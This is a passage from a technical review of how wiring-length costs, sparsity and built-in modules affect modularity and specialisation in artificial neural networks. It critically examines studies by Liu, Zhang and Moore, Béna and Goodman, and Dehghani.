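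Liu and colleagues trained a network to compute two outputs, each depending on a different pair of its four inputs. With a cost on connection length, the network split into two modules, one for each output, while its error rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074. On a regression problem, an L1 penalty alone gave a fairly sparse network that they describe as neither modular nor as sparse as it could be.

That comparison relies on diagrams of the networks, and how modular a diagram looks depends on where the nodes are drawn, which has no effect on the modularity score Q. Liu and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks lack modules because neither the error nor the usual penalties change when nodes in a layer trade places. But Q doesn't change either, so a network trained with the L1 penalty could have clear modules whose nodes are scattered across the page. Swapping nodes makes modules visible and can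 raise Q only indirectly, by changing which connections the wiring-cost penalty shrinks afterwards.

The diagrams also give little idea of density. They show every weight, but the networks look sparse because the thinnest lines are invisible. Density, the share of possible connections that are present, may have changed little.

In another of their tasks, the length cost produced modules that do not correspond to parts of the problem. A network that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59 formed three parallel modules. Removing any one of them reduced the network's accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent. Liu and colleagues compare this to voting, with each module contributing to the same answer.

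Two other studies from 2023 applied spatial costs to recurrent networks, whose nodes send signals back to one another over time. *Growing Brains* (2023) trained a network on 20 cognitive tasks with Liu and colleagues' method and found that nodes with similar functions ended up close together and connected to each other. *Spatially-embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience* (Achterberg, 2023) described networks in three-dimensional space that learned simple inferences while sparse connections limited communication between their nodes. These networks also became modular, but they were both sparse and spatial, so it is unclear which property mattered. The same problem applies to *Paying the price for reach* (2025), in which a stronger spatial penalty made networks sparser, shortened their connections and raised their modularity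 at the same time.

### Holding the number of connections fixed

Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, avoided this difficulty by keeping the number of connections constant during training. Their networks had 131 recurrent nodes placed at random around a circle and, in the example they illustrate, 1,500 connections, a density of about 0.09. At intervals, the training algorithm deleted some connections and added the same number elsewhere, choosing short connections more often than long ones. Each connection's cost was its length multiplied by the absolute value of its weight.

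The networks learned to recognise human activities such as walking, sitting and falling, with the strength of the cost ranging from 0.00001 to 0.01. Modularity (Q) rose considerably as the cost increased, peaked near the range where accuracy was best, and then fell along with accuracy when the cost became too strong. This happened with three algorithms for replacing connections.

Sparsity cannot explain this rise, because the density did not change. Weaker weights cannot explain it directly either, because Zhang and colleagues calculated Q from the presence or absence of connections, not their strengths. The most likely cause is short wiring, which creates clusters regardless of the task. Each node has about 23 connections, counting both directions, so Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula gives a Q of a little under 0.2 by chance. The length cost has to account for any modularity above that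 level.

Networks trained with a wiring cost had more specialised modules. Zhang and colleagues removed one module at a time and measured the loss of accuracy on each activity. In networks trained with the cost, the loss varied more between activities and between modules, and the difference was significant in every comparison. The nodes' positions were random, so the layout did not determine in advance which nodes should serve which activity, and the networks must have acquired this specialisation during training.

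The positions of nodes can also matter beyond a general preference for short connections. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* placed the nodes of recurrent networks where regions lie in the human brain. Only networks with the regions in their true arrangement predicted people's brain activity. During training, the wiring first came to fit the geometry, then lost part of that fit as the networks learned their task. The task and the length cost therefore favored somewhat different wiring.

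### Modules built in from the start

In all these experiments, modules had to emerge. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built them in, to find out when structural modules also divide the work between them. Their networks had two modules of n nodes. Every node was connected to all the nodes in its own module, and a share p of the possible connections between the modules was present. A proportion 1/(1 + p) of all connections therefore lay inside a module, while the expected share is one half, which gives

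$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

The density of the whole network is (1 + p)/2, so removing connections between the modules both lowers the density and raises Q. But these networks are never sparse, because their density is still one half when Q reaches its maximum of 0.5.

Each module received an image of one digit. The network had to report one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether they had the same parity (both odd or both even). In principle, each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module only that digit's parity. Béna and Goodman tested specialisation in three ways, including training a separate network to identify a digit from one module's activity.

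With 25 nodes in each module, specialisation was weak even when Q exceeded 0.4, which happens when p is below 0.11 and the modules share fewer than about 70 of the 625 possible connections in each direction. Specialisation rose sharply only when very few connections remained between the modules. When both modules saw both digits, the number of nodes mattered most, and the modules specialised when each was too small to recognise two digits. Specialisation also disappeared when the two digits were strongly correlated, because knowing one then revealed much about the other.

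A high Q is therefore poor evidence that modules do different jobs. Modules specialise here when the task can be divided and the network has too few of the particular connections or nodes that would let one module do the other's work. Sparsity in general does not produce this specialisation.

*Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* reports a similar result for a network trained to remember two independent items. The nodes responded to mixtures of both items unless training also penalised the information that two groups of nodes shared. As in the retina task under selection for performance alone, giving the task separate parts was not enough to make the network handle them separately. The penalty acted directly on information and did not require a cost on connections.

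### Evolved reservoirs

*Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (Nima Dehghani, 2026) studies the reservoir networks mentioned earlier, which learn only at the output and whose connection cost fell while their modularity held steady. They had to forecast the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which generates a chaotic pattern along a line of 64 points.

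Evolution tuned five settings rather than individual connections: the number of nodes, the mean degree, the strength of the inputs, a setting for training the output, and the spectral radius (the largest absolute value of the weight matrix's eigenvalues, which affects how long activity persists). The computer then placed each reservoir's connections at random. Selection favoured low forecasting error, regardless of cost or modularity. Each generation had 300 reservoirs, and the average cost fell from about 68 to about 29.

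Dehghani attributes the steady modularity to selection for an intermediate level, which he puts at 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. But 0 and 1 on that scale are the lowest and highest Q in the population, −0.028 and 0.036. His 0.44 therefore corresponds to a Q of zero (0.028/0.064), which means no modularity. The average Q was within 0.002 of zero from the first generation on, so selection is not needed to explain why it stayed steady.

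These values also differ from the optimised Q that the sparsity argument concerns, which can never be negative, because Dehghani divided the networks by label propagation. In this method, each node repeatedly adopts the most common label among its neighbours, without any search for the highest Q. A random network with few connections per node would have a clearly positive optimised Q, as earlier sections showed, even if label propagation found no modules.

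The lower cost also doesn't show that the reservoirs became sparser. The cost combined the total weight of the connections, the density, and the average number of steps between nodes. After placing the connections, the computer rescales all the weights to give the chosen spectral radius. In a random network with positive weights, the spectral radius is roughly the average total weight of a node's incoming connections. Rescaling therefore makes the total weight about equal to the number of nodes times the spectral radius, however many connections there are. If the number of connections doubles, each becomes about half as strong. Evolution could have lowered the total weight with smaller reservoirs or a smaller spectral radius. The average number of steps tends to rise as a network loses connections, because signals have to take longer routes.

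The forecasting task probably does not explain the missing modules. Each input point drives its own block of nodes, so a reservoir could in principle have developed a module for each stretch of the line. But the random placement of connections ignored the blocks, and none of the five settings could change that, so selection could not favour connections within a block. It could still affect chance modularity through the size and mean degree of the reservoirs.

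The study therefore does not test whether selection for a task arranges connections into modules. It could still test the simpler part of the sparsity argument, using each generation's mean degree and an algorithm that searches for the division with the highest Q. If mean degree fell while network size stayed about the same, this optimised Q should have risen and its z-score should have stayed near zero.
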